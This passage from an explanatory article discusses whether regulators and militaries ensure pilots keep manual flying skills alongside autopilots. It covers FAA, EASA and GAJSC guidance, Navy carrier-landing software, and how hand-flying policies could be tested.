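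In January 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that the agency had limited ability to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and no adequate way to ensure that airlines trained pilots to monitor the automation and keep up their manual skills. The inspector general recommended that the FAA give airlines ways to measure how well pilots monitor, and set standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. In November 2022 the FAA published much fuller guidance on flight path management, which was again advisory.

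| Measure | What it covers | Binding on US airlines? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA safety alert, 2013 | Manual flying on ordinary flights and in training | No |
| FAA training rule, in force since 2019 | Listed manual manoeuvres in a simulator | Yes |
| FAA guidance, 2022 | Manual flying, monitoring and use of automation | No |

US airline pilots have to practise certain manual skills in a simulator, but no federal rule requires them to take control from a working autopilot at set intervals. An airline can encourage manual flying, as the NTSB wanted Asiana to do, or leave the choice to each pilot. Pilots who fly by hand least may need the practice most, and a policy that only permits manual flying could easily leave them without it.

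European regulators have required airline pilots to train for upsets since 2016. *Conversation Aviation* (2026), a magazine from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), ranks aircraft upset as the highest risk in commercial air transport. It lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences, alongside mode confusion, high workload and unexpected behaviour of the weather or the automation. Upsets might be more common without the training, so the ranking doesn't show that the training has failed.

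### The warning to private pilots in November 2026

The newest official statement concerns general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee is a partnership between government and industry that analyses safety data (FLYING, *GAJSC Completes Draft of Work Focused on Controlled Flight Into Terrain*). On 16 November 2026 it published a briefing on accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the committee's warning that reliance on the autopilot and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to such accidents.

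The committee estimates that about 40 such accidents happen in a typical year and that roughly half are fatal. More than three quarters happen in daylight. The committee also points out that an autopilot can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. For example, the autopilot may keep the aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings or one fuel tank empties faster than the other. The same loss of feedback can hide an overheating engine. A pilot who takes the controls for a minute might feel that the aircraft has become heavy on one side.

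The committee advises pilots to learn the limits of their equipment, know how to disconnect it quickly and practise flying by hand regularly. The advice is voluntary and does not specify how often to practise. A year earlier, the Arizona Pilots Association's *Overreliance on Automation* (2025) presented outreach material based on another of the committee's studies, which concluded that reliance on automation may have contributed to a significant number of fatal losses of control.

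Neither warning includes a count of the accidents to which automation contributed. The briefing does give figures for other causes. In a study of 41 accidents, for example, 11 pilots flying under visual rules continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. The committee also credits better cockpit technology with reducing this kind of accident overall. Its advice to practise is sensible, but it doesn't show that a private pilot would be safer with the autopilot off.

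### Manual practice in military service

Military services usually specify practice in more detail than civil regulators, but they mostly count flying in general. The US Army sets minimum flying hours for its aviators every six months, and the US Air Force sets numbers of sorties and training events. The flight engineer's squadron could meet a requirement for hours while the software ran his engines the whole time. To preserve his manual skill, the squadron would have to count the minutes he had control, and preferably the faults he handled in a simulator.

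Carrier landing is a better example of manual practice alongside automation. The US Navy has had equipment that can land an aircraft on a ship automatically since the 1960s, yet its pilots still rehearse on a runway ashore before they go to sea. A specially trained officer watches and grades each approach. Newer flight-control software, called Precision Landing Modes, leaves pilots in control but holds the aircraft's path much more steadily, so they make far fewer corrections. Rehearsing with this software on would keep pilots used to the ship's approach pattern but would do much less to maintain their ability to land without it, so they would also have to fly some approaches with it off.

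The Navy has also reduced early practice as the software has improved. In 2025 it stopped requiring student pilots bound for its fighters to land on a carrier before qualifying as naval aviators. They now make their first carrier landings later, while learning to fly their fleet aircraft. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which automation weakens people's ability to intervene and organisations respond by automating more. The Navy's change might become an example of this cycle, or it might be a sensible saving if the software almost never fails. That depends on how well the new pilots land when the software does fail.

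### Whether anyone has tested the rules

No regulator seems to have published a comparison of accident rates, or of pilots' manual skill, under different rules on hand flying. The FAA could hardly have made one in 2016 because it did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. The recommendations made after Air France 447 and Asiana 214 rest on investigators' reasoning about particular crews and on research such as the simulator studies of airline pilots.

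Accident rates would be a very slow test of regular hand flying in any case. Suppose that loss of control causes one fatal accident in every ten million airline flights, and that regular hand flying would halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 490 million flights under each policy, or 980 million in total. At nearly 40 million flights a year, the world's airlines would take about 25 years to fly them.

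Airlines could get an answer much sooner by studying smaller errors. They already record speed, height and engine thrust on most flights. An airline could introduce a hand-flying policy in one randomly chosen group of crews first, then compare how steadily those crews and the rest held their speed on later manual approaches. It would also have to check that the extra hand flying did not cause more unstable approaches, the main safety risk of such a policy. Graded Navy landings are an even more convenient record. The Navy could compare grades for approaches flown with the landing software off between pilots who trained before the 2025 change and those who trained after it.
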